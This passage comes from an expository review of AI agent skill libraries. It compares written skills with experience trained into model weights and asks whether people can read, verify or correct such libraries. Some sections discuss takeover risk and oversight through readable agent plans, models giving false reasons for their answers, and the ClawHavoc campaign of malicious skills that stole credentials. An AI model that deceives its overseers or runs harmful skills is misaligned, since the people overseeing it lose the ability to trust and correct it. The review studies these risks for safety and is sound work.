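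| Measuring in a simulated laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% |
| Correcting database queries | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% |

Adding records improved the score by about two and a half times as much as training did. A second training method, which taught the model to imitate what it would have written after seeing a successful attempt or feedback, scored 27.1%, slightly worse than with no learning. Combining records with reinforcement learning gave the best result, 51.6%.

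Three of the settings had only 21 or 22 tasks, and the fourth, the database, had 44. Weight training tends to need more examples than that, and on the database it did as well as the records. A longer test might therefore narrow the gap, particularly once the records no longer all fit in the prompt.

Agents that had the records spent less time looking up how the setting worked, as intended, but they also skipped checks on the task at hand. On the database, they increasingly submitted a query without running one first. Agents trained by reinforcement learning kept more of these checks. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning rewards the whole of a successful attempt, including the checks.

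These were raw records, but a library is normally more selective. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights*, come closer to testing skills. Using three models of seven or eight billion weights, they split the experience of agents that operate phone apps into four kinds of item, then put the same items either in the prompt, as notes, or into the weights. The last column gives the difference in success on new tasks in a simulated phone.

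| Kind of item | Example | Better place |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Where the search field is on the screen | Weights, by 4.9 points |
| Lesson | An action that failed, and the one that then worked | Weights, by 1.5 points |
| State fact | What must be true before a button works | Prompt, by 4.1 points |
| Procedure | The steps for saving a city in a weather app | Prompt, by 4.2 points |

Overall, putting experience in the prompt and training it into the weights worked almost equally well. The three models averaged 19% on these tasks without any experience, 28.5% with all of it in the prompt, and 28.0% with all of it in the weights. Storing each kind of item where it worked better raised the average to 33%.

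Procedures, the items most like skills, raised success by 5.2 points when stored as notes but by only 1.0 when used as training data. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to how often an item recurs. The location of a search field, for example, comes up in many unrelated tasks, so training covers it repeatedly. A procedure rarely recurs outside its own type of task, so it gets few training updates. When the researchers copied every procedure eight times in the training data, the gain from training rose by 3.5 points, which closed most of the gap.

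A procedure is also useful only at the right moment. The software normally chose notes by comparing the current screen with the one where the agent had learned the procedure. When it chose them by the wording of the task instead, their benefit fell by 3.9 points, so most of the benefit came from matching the screens. The rule for when to use a procedure is the applicability condition C in the four-part definition of a skill, and training does not store it separately.

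*D-Skill* (Yuan, Li and Gonzalez, 2026) used a stronger agent's experience to teach a weaker one. A model compared how the two agents had handled the same tasks and wrote the differences into a single SKILL.md file. A skill written from 99 spreadsheet tasks raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on 200 new tasks from 28.0% to 73.1%, close to the stronger agent's 78.5%. The skill did better than training the weaker model for one pass over the stronger agent's runs, and about as well as training it for several passes.

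The two methods didn't use exactly the same experience, because the written skill also drew on the weaker agent's own runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which wrote the skill, may also have contributed some knowledge of spreadsheets. Still, written skills work with models whose weights are private, which outsiders often can't train.

None of these three experiments stored the experience as code. Researchers could test this by giving one copy of an agent's model a library of successful programs from an agent like Voyager, training another copy on the same programs, and comparing the two on new tasks with equal compute. Code might do better than notes because it runs without the model having to interpret it. It might also do worse, as in the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where text procedures beat the same procedures rewritten as Python tools.

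### Moving to a new model

Developers often replace their models, and experience stored in a model's weights doesn't carry over to its replacement. Wu and colleagues gave procedures from an eight-billion-parameter model to a larger model of the same family. The procedures raised the larger model's success rate by 3.2 points when supplied as notes, but lowered it by 1.4 points when used as training data.

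The difference was larger when the procedures came from a different family of models. Using them as notes raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 3.6 points, but training on them lowered it by 7.5. Qwen and the model that supplied the procedures would often have taken different actions on the same screen, and training made Qwen less likely to act in ways that had worked for it. When Qwen reads a note, it can use the information without changing how it otherwise acts.

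Most of the gain from training on procedures came from practice. Models trained only on their own successful runs, which contained nothing new for them to learn, gained about as much as models trained on all their procedures. After an upgrade, the new model has to repeat that practice.

### What each use costs

A written skill lengthens the prompt each time the agent loads it, and an agent usually resends its whole prompt at every step. Experience trained into the weights adds nothing to the prompt, and *Route to Remember* makes this its main argument for putting a user's facts into the weights.

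Learning with fixed weights also takes compute and money. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) counts the model calls an agent makes while practising and revising its library, including those for revisions that the software rejects, for example because the code is malformed. In Chen and colleagues' robot study, 2,500 program-editing sessions cost $36,500 in model use, or about $15 each. Running the simulations cost another $70,000.

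Whether training pays off depends on how often the agent will use what it learned. If training costs F dollars more than writing the skill, and loading the skill adds c dollars to every task, training becomes cheaper after

n = F / c

tasks. Suppose a written skill for downloading invoices takes up 3,000 tokens and the agent makes 20 model calls per task. That adds 60,000 tokens, or 3 cents at a price of 50 cents per million. If training costs $300 more than writing the skill, it takes 10,000 tasks to earn that back. Many providers charge less for text they have just processed, which would push the number higher.

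With code, c can be negative. A stored function that downloads the invoices in one call saves the agent many steps, and code skills did save a large number of tokens on repetitive tasks. When c is negative, training never becomes cheaper than the library unless it also shortens the task.

Model upgrades are another disadvantage of training. A company that downloads 100 invoices a day would need 100 days to recover the $300. If it switches to a new model before then, it has to pay for training again, but it can reuse the written skill unchanged.

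## What happens when library skills are trained into the weights?

Training can move much of the competence in a skill library into the model's weights. In two tests, trained agents completed almost as many tasks without the library as with it, or slightly more. After such training, the skill files are a poorer guide to what the agent will do.

### A fast library and slow training

A library can change after every task, but the agent has to find the right skill each time and keep it in the prompt while it works. Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) report in *SKILL0* that an agent in the household simulator ALFWorld used about 2,210 tokens per step with written skills, while a similar agent without them used 1,020. Training skills into the weights is slower than changing a library, but afterwards the agent has no skill to find or read.

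Some systems therefore use both. New lessons are quickly added to the library, and some are later trained into the weights, a step that Yubo Li's survey calls consolidation. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works this way. After a few failures, a model reads the records and writes new skills, such as making a backup copy before changing a file. These take effect at once. Training waits until there are enough new records and the user is away, because loading new weights briefly interrupts the service. The software treats the user as away during sleeping hours, after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse input, or during a meeting in the user's calendar.

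Updating the library can make earlier training records outdated. Suppose the agent fails on Monday because it made no backup, and the library gains the backup rule that evening. Training on Monday's failure would penalise the model for a mistake that the library has already fixed. MetaClaw therefore labels each record with the version of the library in use, and discards older records when the library changes.

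Over 30 simulated workdays, Kimi-K2.5 scored 21.4% with no learning, 28.3% with skills, and 40.6% with skills and training. On tasks that required an output file, the share of fully correct files stayed at 2.0% with skills alone and rose to 16.5% with training. In one task, the skills included instructions for writing the date, but the agent left out a required field until its weights were trained. Xia and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include the trained model without its library or a model trained without one, so it can't show whether the model absorbed the skills during training or learned something else.

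### SAGE: training a model to write reusable functions

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, ran the trained model without its library. Their method, SAGE, uses AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps such as Gmail, Spotify and the payment service Venmo. Each scenario has three tasks with similar instructions for different simulated users.

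The agent usually defines a Python function and then calls it, rather than calling the apps directly. The only check before a function enters the library is that it runs without an error. Unlike Voyager's skills, these functions are not allowed to call one another.

Qwen2.5-32B, the model they trained, was bad at this to begin with. They first trained it to imitate 1,129 examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reinforcement learning then used pairs of tasks from the same scenario. The agent starts the first task with an empty library and the second with the functions it wrote during the first. Let r₁ and r₂ be the completed shares of the two tasks, from 0 to 1. The rewards are

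R₁ = r₁ + 1 if both tasks succeed and the second uses a function from the first

R₂ = r₂ + 1 if the second task succeeds and uses a function from the first

| What happens | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed, and the second uses a function from the first | 2 | 2 |
| Both succeed without reuse | 1 | 1 |
| The first is half complete, but the second succeeds with one of its functions | 0.5 | 2 |
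| The first succeeds, but the second uses its function and is only 60% complete | 1 | 0.6 |

The agent attempts each pair of tasks eight times, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. A function from the first task earns the bonus only if the agent uses it in a later success, a requirement Voyager did not have. The reward is the same whether or not the function caused that success.

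In one scenario, the agent had to message a user's parents and siblings who had no Venmo account. It wrote five functions, including ones to log in to the phone app and check who had an account. The next task involved siblings and roommates, and the agent completed it by calling all five functions again.

Wang, Yan and colleagues tested each stage with the library and with an empty one, on 168 tasks in 56 scenarios. A scenario counts as complete only if all three of its tasks succeed.

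| Model | Library at test | Tasks | Whole scenarios | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Yes | 30.7% | 19.6% | 13.4 |
| Before training | No | 34.7% | 14.9% | 16.4 |
| After imitating Claude | Yes | 55.2% | 41.7% | 11.4 |
| After imitating Claude | No | 54.8% | 39.9% | 13.5 |
| After SAGE | Yes | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 |
| After SAGE | No | 71.4% | 54.8% | 16.0 |
| Same start, reinforcement learning without a library | No | 66.1% | 51.2% | 12.8 |

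Training raised the share of completed tasks by about 41 points, while the trained agent's library adds 0.6 points, or about one task. Nearly all of the ability to complete a task is therefore in the weights. The library still saves about four steps per task and helps the agent complete every task in about three more scenarios. Since the total number of completed tasks barely changes, the library's main effect is to make tasks in the same scenario succeed or fail together, as one would expect when they share functions.

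The last row suggests that practising with a library improved the weights too. The SAGE model completed 71.4% of tasks with an empty library, compared with 66.1% for the model that never had a library. Part of this lead may come from extra practice, because SAGE collected 384 attempts per training step and the standard setup collected 288.

Wang, Yan and colleagues also report that SAGE generates 59% fewer tokens than a model trained by reinforcement learning without a library, but that model never imitated Claude. The model in the last row, which did imitate Claude, used 1,284 tokens per task, fewer than SAGE's 1,475, so the saving seems to come from the imitation.

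In the test, the agent received functions only from the same scenario. When it instead had to search for functions by their meaning across all scenarios, whole-scenario success fell from 60.7% to 56.0%.

### SKILL0: withdrawing the library during training

SAGE keeps its library, whereas SKILL0 aims to train a model that doesn't need one. SKILL0's skills are written instructions, stored in six files for ALFWorld. The steps in the heating file are to take the object to the microwave, open the door, put the object in and heat it.

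Training has three stages, during which the agent sees at most six files, then three, then none. Every ten training steps, the software tests how much each file helps on matching tasks:

Δ = success with the file − success without it

It drops files that don't help and keeps the most helpful of the rest, up to the limit. In practice Δ first rises, as the model learns to follow the files, and then falls towards zero as it learns to manage without them.

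Lu and colleagues varied this procedure with a model of three billion weights:

| Skills during training | Tested with skills | Tested without skills |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful files, withdrawn in three stages | 86.3% | 87.9% |
| Helpful files, up to six throughout | 85.9% | 72.6% |
| Random files, withdrawn in three stages | 76.6% | 62.9% |
| Helpful files, withdrawn in five stages | 70.3% | 71.1% |
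| None | Not tested | 78.9% |

With the standard procedure, the model scored slightly higher without its skills than with them. The model that could keep up to six helpful files throughout training scored about the same as the first when both used their skills, but its score fell 13 points without them. Two agents that score almost the same with their skills can therefore differ in how much of their ability is in the weights rather than the skill files.

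Where the competence was held also varied by task within one model. At the end of training, removing the files from the second model in the table cut its success at heating tasks from 95.2% to 25.8%, while its success at cleaning tasks went from 97% to 100%, so it still needed the files only for heating.

The procedure is fragile. Withdrawing the skills in five stages, which should have been gentler, made the model perform worse than if it had never seen any. SKILL0's lead also shrinks as the model gets larger. With three billion weights, it beat a simplified version of SkillRL, an agent that keeps its skills, by 87.9% to 82.4%. With seven billion, the two tied on ALFWorld, and SkillRL led by 47.1% to 44.4% on questions that require a search.

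### Deciding what to absorb

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Skill Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, argue against moving every skill from the library into the weights, because weights have limited capacity and a rarely used procedure may not be worth the training. Their system leaves out one skill at a time, measures the effect, and retires only skills that no longer help. It kept a small library for ALFWorld and a shopping site but almost no skills for search questions, and it beat the best competing methods by 7.1 points on average. *SkillCore* (2026) similarly puts general procedures in the weights and task-specific ones in files.

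Another problem is that a model can succeed with a skill in its prompt without having learned the skill. *SKILLC* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs the same tasks with and without skills in each training update, and gives extra credit for success without them. When tested without skills, its model beat the strongest earlier method of this kind by 5.5% on ALFWorld and 4.4% on the shopping site.

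A model can learn a skill without reading it, through distillation, in which it learns to reproduce the output of a better-informed model. *Distill Skills into Weights, Not Prompts* (2026) uses two copies of a small model, a teacher that reads the skill and a student that doesn't. The student scored 50.4, compared with 46.6 for a model that saw the skill in training but was tested without it, and 45.5 for ordinary reinforcement learning. When the teacher didn't read the skill either, the student scored 48.0, so only about half of the gain over ordinary reinforcement learning came from the skill.

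Most of these methods train written advice into the weights. *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from code that checks each action before the agent carries it out. One part of each program determines whether to intervene, and the other changes the action or adds a warning. For example, if the agent is about to answer before reading its sources, a program can make it read them first. On web-search questions, these programs raised accuracy from 31.2% to 51.0% without training. Training on the corrected actions raised it to between 59.3% and 62.5%, depending on the method. These scores alone don't show how much of the improvement comes from what the model learned and how much from corrections the programs still make.

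### From an agent's prompts to an image model

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation*, used a teacher and a student to train an image generator. Their agent turns a short request into a detailed prompt for a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise in steps. The agent checks the picture, revises the prompt if needed, and builds up written skills for improving its prompts.

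For training, the researchers recorded each request with the agent's final prompt. The teacher copy of the image model receives both, while the student receives only the request. At each step of image generation, training moves the student's prediction closer to the teacher's. The table gives averages over four benchmarks.

| What the image model works with | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
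| The request alone | 60.5 | 65.1 |
| The agent without skills | 79.3 | 82.3 |
| The agent with skills learned for that version | 81.8 | 84.2 |

Without the agent, the trained model gained 4.6 points, about a fifth of what the agent and its skills had added. The rest of that gain still depends on the agent writing the prompt and checking the picture.

The skills had contributed only 2.6 points of the original gain, and the trained model recovered those points with an agent that had no skills. The researchers then cleared the library and let the agent learn new skills, which raised the average score again but lowered the score on one benchmark from 73.7 to 69.5. The training used whole prompts, which also contain the agent's other revisions, so the result doesn't show that the model absorbed those particular skills.

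### What the files still tell a reader

While a procedure exists only as a file, a reader can at least see what the agent has to work with. Training may add a second copy in the weights, which nobody can read. Suppose a model has learned the steps for downloading invoices, and the supplier then renames its export button. Someone can correct the file in a minute, but the weights still hold the old steps. If the developers have cleared the library, as Wang, Liu and colleagues did, they no longer have a written record of what went into the weights unless they saved a copy.

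Training can also put mistakes into the weights. When the teacher in the image experiment received prompts from unrelated tasks, the trained model scored below the original on two of the four benchmarks. On the other two, it still made 73% to 80% of the usual gain. Much of the usual gain on those two therefore can't have come from the content of the right prompts, and reading those prompts wouldn't have shown this.

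Knowledge trained into the weights may also be hard for a model to ignore when it doesn't apply. *Prior-as-Skill* (2026) examines a vision model that learns the usual order of events in a series of images. Versions that stored more of this order in their weights did better when the decisive images were missing, but worse when the images contradicted that order. A skill file has an advantage here because the software can leave it out of the prompt.

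Taking a skill away is the basic test of whether the weights hold it, but the result is easy to misread. In *Beyond Gain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out that a skill makes no difference in two opposite cases, when the model can already do the task alone and when it fails with or without the skill. A published rule that retires skills with little effect would have removed 57.5% of the skills in the second group. They recommend looking at the model's score without the skill instead.

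By that measure, 18 of the SkillsBench skills tested were unnecessary for Qwen3.6-27B. Deleting them caused no detectable loss in performance, while deleting the whole library lowered it by 19.1 points. But the 18 skills affected only 17 of 81 tasks, so the test could have missed a loss of up to about 11 points on those tasks. Nobody had trained the model on these files, so a skill file can be redundant when it is first installed.

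Which files are redundant also depends on the model. Wang, Yao and colleagues tested four models on a larger set of skills and got contradictory verdicts for 37% of them. The same file can give one model an ability it lacks and repeat what another can already do, so the text alone doesn't show whether a file is redundant.

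## What can a person learn about an agent by reading its library?

A person who reads a code skill library can learn what each stored function does and may spot faults that no run has exposed. The library doesn't show which function the agent will call next, what the agent can do without any stored function, or what goal it is pursuing. Researchers have often described such programs as readable but have seldom tested this by asking people to read them.

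### What a reader can find in stored code

Reading can reveal faults in code that has never run. Someone who reads craftWoodenPlanks line by line can see that one branch never sets the kind of wood. A reader who knows the recipe could also notice that smeltFiveRawIron checks for a furnace but not for coal.

A person can also search the whole library. If craftFurnace has a mistake, a text search finds every function that calls it. A search for "acacia" would find programs that work with only one kind of wood. When an agent revises a skill, standard software can list the lines that changed, so the person needs to read only those. Comparing a model's weights before and after a training step would give only a long list of changed numbers. A person can test one function by itself, in a new world and with a chosen inventory.

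Programs had these advantages before language models began writing them. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for a program that drove similarly. They argued that the program was easier to interpret and verify than the network. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) adds that people who know only basic programming can find and fix problems in such programs.

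### Proving what a skill will do

A test covers only the cases that somebody tries. Formal verification instead proves that a program has a certain property in every case, and a computer can check the proof.

Voyager's stone shovel program, which makes any missing planks and sticks before crafting the shovel, is simple enough to check by hand. Let p be the number of acacia planks the agent has when it needs to make sticks. If p is at least 2, it has enough. If p is 0 or 1, the program mines one log and makes four planks from it, which leaves

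p + 4 ≥ 4

planks. The agent therefore always has the two planks it needs for sticks, whatever it started with. Two planks make four sticks, so it also has enough sticks for the shovel.

This proof holds only if the mining step brings back an acacia log, which it won't in an oak forest. Any proof about a skill depends on similar assumptions about the primitives and the world, which are harder to describe exactly than the skill itself.

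For larger programs, software can do the searching. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with a simulated moon lander. A person specifies a range of situations, such as being close to the ground, and an unwanted action, such as pushing downwards. The software then either finds a situation in that range where the lander would take that action or proves that none exists. For the invoice function, a person could ask whether any input would make it open a page outside the supplier's website.

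The same method can also verify small neural networks, but Kohler and colleagues found that the time needed rose steeply with network size, in line with earlier theoretical work. Their networks were tiny compared with a language model.

Verifying large programs has taken a great deal of expert work. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Most stored skills are far shorter than seL4, so proofs about single skills should take much less effort.

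Somebody still has to choose what to prove. A proof might establish that a download function never deletes a file, but it wouldn't show whether the user wanted the invoices it downloaded.

### Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) extends the case for readability from single functions to whole agents. Its "language agents", which include Voyager and AutoGPT, keep their goals, plans and observations as sentences. The software around the model determines how each sentence affects what the agent does. A person can therefore learn the agent's goal and plan by reading them, and stop the agent if the plan is dangerous.

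The two philosophers accept that the language model itself remains opaque. They point out that human decisions also depend on connections between neurons that nobody can interpret, yet people can usually explain one another's actions in terms of beliefs and desires.

They apply the argument to an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, who uses six propositions to assess the danger of losing control of very capable AI. Assuming that such AI exists, they multiply the probabilities of the last four, which gives

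0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 10%

The third of these four propositions is that an AI's pursuit of power grows until it permanently disempowers humanity. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this is much less likely if the AI's plans are readable, because people could detect the problem earlier. In one calculation they cut this probability to a tenth, which would reduce the total to about 1%. They also lower two of the other probabilities because goals in plain language are easier to specify, which brings the total to 0.05%. These cuts are illustrative rather than measured. With smaller cuts, the total is 1.9%.

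Sentences stored in a library need not have their ordinary meaning. The software could save the opposite of every task, then reverse it before acting. The agent would work normally, but its files would mislead anyone who took them literally. A person could still interpret the files after reading the software, so the argument still holds, but it requires reading more than the library.

Another objection is that the model might have goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the model receives no indication that its answers control an agent. Because its weights are fixed, it would also have to store any long-term plan in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

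The first part of this reply doesn't fit Voyager well. GPT-4's prompt lists completed and failed tasks, and when a program fails, the next prompt includes the program and the game's messages. A capable model could easily infer from these prompts that it is part of a loop. It also wouldn't need to store a plan that it would produce again in similar situations. The premise that the weights are fixed no longer holds for systems such as SAGE, which train the model on its work as an agent.

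A model's written reasoning can also misstate how the model reached its answer. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers notes that step-by-step reasoning is useful because it is already in ordinary language. But it often misdescribes what happened inside the model, and it probably leaves a lot out. He cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which models gave false reasons for their answers.

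Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini respond that Turpin and colleagues put misleading hints in the prompts, that agents wouldn't receive such hints, and that GPT-4 didn't make these mistakes when they tried a similar test. But a skill library puts suggestions into the prompt all the time, and some are wrong, like the units in the 3D-scan skill from SkillsBench.

Stored code avoids part of this problem. An agent may not follow its plan or act as its explanation describes, but when a stored function runs, the computer executes the same lines that a person reads. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument is therefore stronger for what happens inside a function than for the decisions that lead up to calling it.

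Inchul Yum accepts that language agents are easier to control but concludes that they increase the overall danger, because criminals can control them more easily too. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini replies that many of the harms Yum lists, such as more surveillance, would come from better AI models in any case. Yum's list also omits people losing control of an AI, which is the catastrophe the original argument is about.

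### Where to find the agent's goal

Voyager's overall aim, to discover as many different things as possible, is in the prompt that GPT-4 uses to propose tasks, not in the library. When Wang and colleagues gave the library to AutoGPT, the stored programs stayed the same, but the goal became to obtain a single item, such as a compass.

Agents with different aims can need many of the same functions, so a reader may not be able to infer an agent's aim from its library. For example, an agent whose only goal was a diamond would need many of the same tool-crafting programs as an agent that collects things.

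The memory in Ghost in the Minecraft is a little more informative because it lists plans by the item they produce. A reader can see that the agent has learned to get iron ore, but not whether it now needs the ore for a pickaxe or a bucket. That information is in the tree of goals, which GPT-3.5 builds separately for each task.

The same function can also be used for different purposes. A function that fills a bucket with lava could help an agent fuel a furnace or burn down another player's wooden house, depending on what the agent does next. Checking each function separately would miss cases where harmless functions combine to cause harm.

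Someone who wants to know an agent's goals should therefore read its prompts and its record of tasks as well as the library. In Voyager these are also plain text, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have a point about the system as a whole. But someone who downloads a library gets only the skill files.

### What the model adds

A person who knows an agent's goal and has read its library still can't be sure what the agent will do. In Voyager, GPT-4 can call the retrieved programs, copy parts of them, or write something new, and the programs don't contain the reason for its choice.

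A reader can predict more of an agent's behaviour from its library when the stored code determines more of the agent's actions. By the end of training in Crafter, SpeedRunner's stored functions selected most of the agent's actions, so reading them would explain much of its behaviour. But in most of the audited SkillsBench runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agents never opened the skills they had written.

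An agent may load a skill without following it. The models in Orlanski and colleagues' experiments often rebuilt functions that their library already contained, while agents in SWE-Skills-Bench sometimes followed a skill's template even when it contradicted the task's instructions.

A missing function is weak evidence that the agent lacks an ability. Without its library, Voyager still completed nearly all its tasks in a new world, because GPT-4 could write the necessary code. A stored function doesn't prove that the agent has the ability either, since the function may be faulty or the agent may fail to find it.

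Names and descriptions can mislead as well. For example, TroVE's is_cube function rejects 8, which is 2 cubed. Voyager finds programs by their descriptions, so a wrong description can retrieve the wrong program, though GPT-4 then sees the code. An agent that uses the Agent Skills format can run a script without reading it. If the instructions describe the script wrongly, neither that agent nor a person who reads only the instructions will notice.

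The stone shovel program shows how far a careful reader of a single skill can get.

| Question | Can the reader tell from the program? |
|---|---|
| What does it make, and from what? | Yes, a stone shovel from cobblestone and sticks |
| Will it work in an oak forest? | Yes, only if the agent already has enough sticks or acacia planks |
| How does the character find and mine the stone? | No, this requires reading the primitives |
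| How often has it worked? | No, one success was enough to store it |
| Will the agent use it the next time it needs a shovel? | No, this depends on retrieval and on GPT-4's choice |
| Could the agent make a shovel without it? | No, though agents without a library reached stone tools about as quickly |
| What does the agent need the shovel for? | No, the task came from GPT-4 and the overall aim from the prompt |

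### Can people understand these programs?

Much of the research on readable programs comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule that selects an agent's action in each situation, and a programmatic policy is one written as a program. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) noted that researchers usually printed a few examples of such policies and called them interpretable, but nobody had systematically tested whether they were easy to interpret. Bashir and colleagues also pointed out that a neural network is a program, in a language for adding layers and nodes, so being a program isn't enough to make a policy interpretable.

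They proposed a test in which GPT-4 explains a program in ordinary language, without programming terms or a line-by-line account. A second copy of GPT-4 sees only the explanation and tries to rebuild the program. If B measures how similarly two programs behave, from 0 to 1, the score for n programs is

score = (1/n) × Σ B(original, rebuilt)

The second copy has five tries per program, and the best one counts. A third copy checks the explanation for programming jargon.

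To see whether the score measures readability, Bashir and colleagues made programs harder to read without changing what the programs did. For example, they added useless lines to policies for a strategy game, and the policies with more useless lines scored lower. This suggests that unused code also makes a skill library harder to understand. However, the score depends on GPT-4's knowledge, and a person who doesn't know strategy games might understand much less. Bashir and colleagues still regard studies with people as the best test.

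Kohler and colleagues also tested readability without human readers. They rewrote about 40,000 small policies as simple Python and compared them on two measures. The time a computer took to choose an action stood in for how hard it is to work out a single decision, and the policy's size in bytes stood in for how hard it is to read the entire policy.

No type of policy was both the quickest and the smallest. Decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, were quicker than neural networks, but a small network could take up less space than a tree with a similar number of parameters. A person can follow one decision by reading a single path through a tree, but must read every branch to check the whole tree. Similarly, following one call in a skill library may take a few minutes even if checking the whole library takes days.

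None of the simple policies that Kohler and colleagues tried could solve the video game Seaquest, where each situation takes 180 numbers to describe. Voyager's short functions can do more because primitives and existing software outside the library do much of the difficult work.

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) turned a neural network that plays Ms. Pac-Man into a decision tree and gave it to 50 participants, who had to work out which action the tree would choose in four situations. Each branch depends on a number that a neural network extracted from the screen. For example, one branch checks whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, but nobody knows what feature 13 means in the game. A correct answer therefore shows that a person can follow the branches, but not that they understand why the agent chooses that action.

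The rules made more sense in a moon-landing game, where the tree tested speed and angle. Voyager's programs have a similar advantage because their primitives have descriptive names like mineBlock. If a library used names such as fn_42, as Stitch does, its code would run just as well, but a reader would learn much less from it.

Qian and colleagues' moon-landing results also show that a model can match most of an agent's decisions and still perform very differently. One tree agreed with the original network in 78% of situations but scored only 45.6% as much. A simpler formula agreed in 73% and scored 198.4% as much as the network. A few decisions can determine how a landing ends, and the same may be true when an agent chooses among skills.

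Other researchers still rely on the form of a program as evidence that people can read it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces tree-shaped programs that match the performance of neural networks, and concludes that people can explain and edit them. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) calls its programs for scheduling work human-readable but leaves studies with people for the future. One of its rules is

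if 1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0, use MWR

MWR prioritises the largest remaining workload. AO is higher when more operations are available, and ST is higher when their lengths vary more. A reader can see that a high AO favours MWR and a high ST counts against it, but to predict the program's choice, the reader has to look up all five values and calculate the sum.

None of these studies had people read a skill library and predict what its agent would do. The closest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues' study of skills drawn from practice, in which a model, GPT-5.4, did no better than guessing when it tried to pick the more useful of two written skills. Written skills are harder to judge than code in one respect, because their effect depends on how another model interprets them.

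### Reading a public collection

People who download skills also have to find out whether the author made a mistake or meant to do harm. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2026 campaign called ClawHavoc, which placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a major marketplace. The skills stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to online services. Users can't work out from this count of known cases how likely a randomly chosen skill is to be harmful.

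ClawHavoc also shows that readable files offer no protection unless somebody reads them before use. Most people can't do this for a large collection. In the SkillRouter pool of about 80,000 skills, the median body is 704 words. At 200 words a minute, reading 200 skills of that length would take about 12 hours, and reading the whole pool would take more than two years of full-time work. Checking code carefully takes longer than reading prose. The median description is 21 words, so someone who reads just the descriptions sees about 3% of the text.

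Ordinary faults are harder to count, because a well-written skill can still make an agent worse. SWE-Skills-Bench found that two of its 98 public skills did significant harm, but only by testing them on real tasks. Someone reading only the skill could not have known that its sensible-looking templates would conflict with a particular task.

Some safeguards don't depend on a person reading every file. Jiang and colleagues discuss recording where each skill came from, giving skills from less trusted sources fewer permissions, and running them in a closed environment that limits the damage they can do. Yubo Li notes that current benchmarks report too little about the safety of skill libraries.

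### Reading the weights instead

Weights now look more readable than they did when Voyager appeared. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued for language agents partly by citing the finding that a single neuron can store unrelated information, for example about dogs and cars. Researchers have since found a way to separate many of these mixtures.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-describes a model's activity using many units, only a few of which are active at a time. Chalmers discusses a 2024 study that used one with 34 million units on Claude 3 Sonnet. Just under half of the units seemed to have an understandable meaning, although Claude itself interpreted them. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers strengthened its activity, Claude talked obsessively about the bridge.

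This narrows the contrast with code, but knowing what single units respond to doesn't give a reader the whole procedure. A reader might find units that respond to wood or to tools without learning in what order the model would make planks, sticks and a shovel. A stored function lists those steps together and in the right order.

The autoencoder's units mostly reveal concepts. If the units for "Australia" and "hot" are both active, the model may be representing that Australia is hot or comparing Australia with somewhere hot. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* adds that the method doesn't clearly reveal goals, which are also missing from a skill library.

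Reading a model's internal activity can still reveal things that a library cannot. In one experiment, researchers decoded the positions of the pieces from the internal activity of a network that played the board game Othello. When they changed the activity that represented one piece, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. A similar method might one day show what a model takes into account when it chooses a skill. So far, researchers have needed the right answers in advance to train the decoder, and these are much easier to get for a board game than for an agent at work.

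Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that attempts to find beliefs and desires inside models are too fragile, and that researchers should start from behaviour. For an agent with a skill library, a log of every call would be a good place to start, because it would show which functions the agent uses, in what order and with what results. In Chen and colleagues' robot study, reports on every skill call revealed an early mistake that was not visible in the final result. The log would also show when an agent does a job without calling the function stored for it, which can happen after training has moved a skill into the weights.

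## Does changing a stored skill change what the agent does?

Changing a stored skill can change what the agent does, mainly on tasks where the agent retrieves and follows the skill. Deleting a skill may do little more than slow the agent down, because the model can often write it again. Repairs work best when they change one faulty step. When models rewrite whole skills without feedback, they tend to remove what made the skills useful.

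### Four ways to correct a skill

Suppose the function that downloads a supplier's invoices also downloads drafts, and the agent pays one of the drafts. A person could correct this in four ways.

| Correction | Invoice example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the skill | Add a line that skips drafts | The agent ignores the function and writes code that includes drafts |
| Delete it | Remove the function | The model writes the function again with the same mistake |
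| Restore an earlier version | Return to last month's function, which skipped drafts | The old function looks for an export button that has since changed its name |
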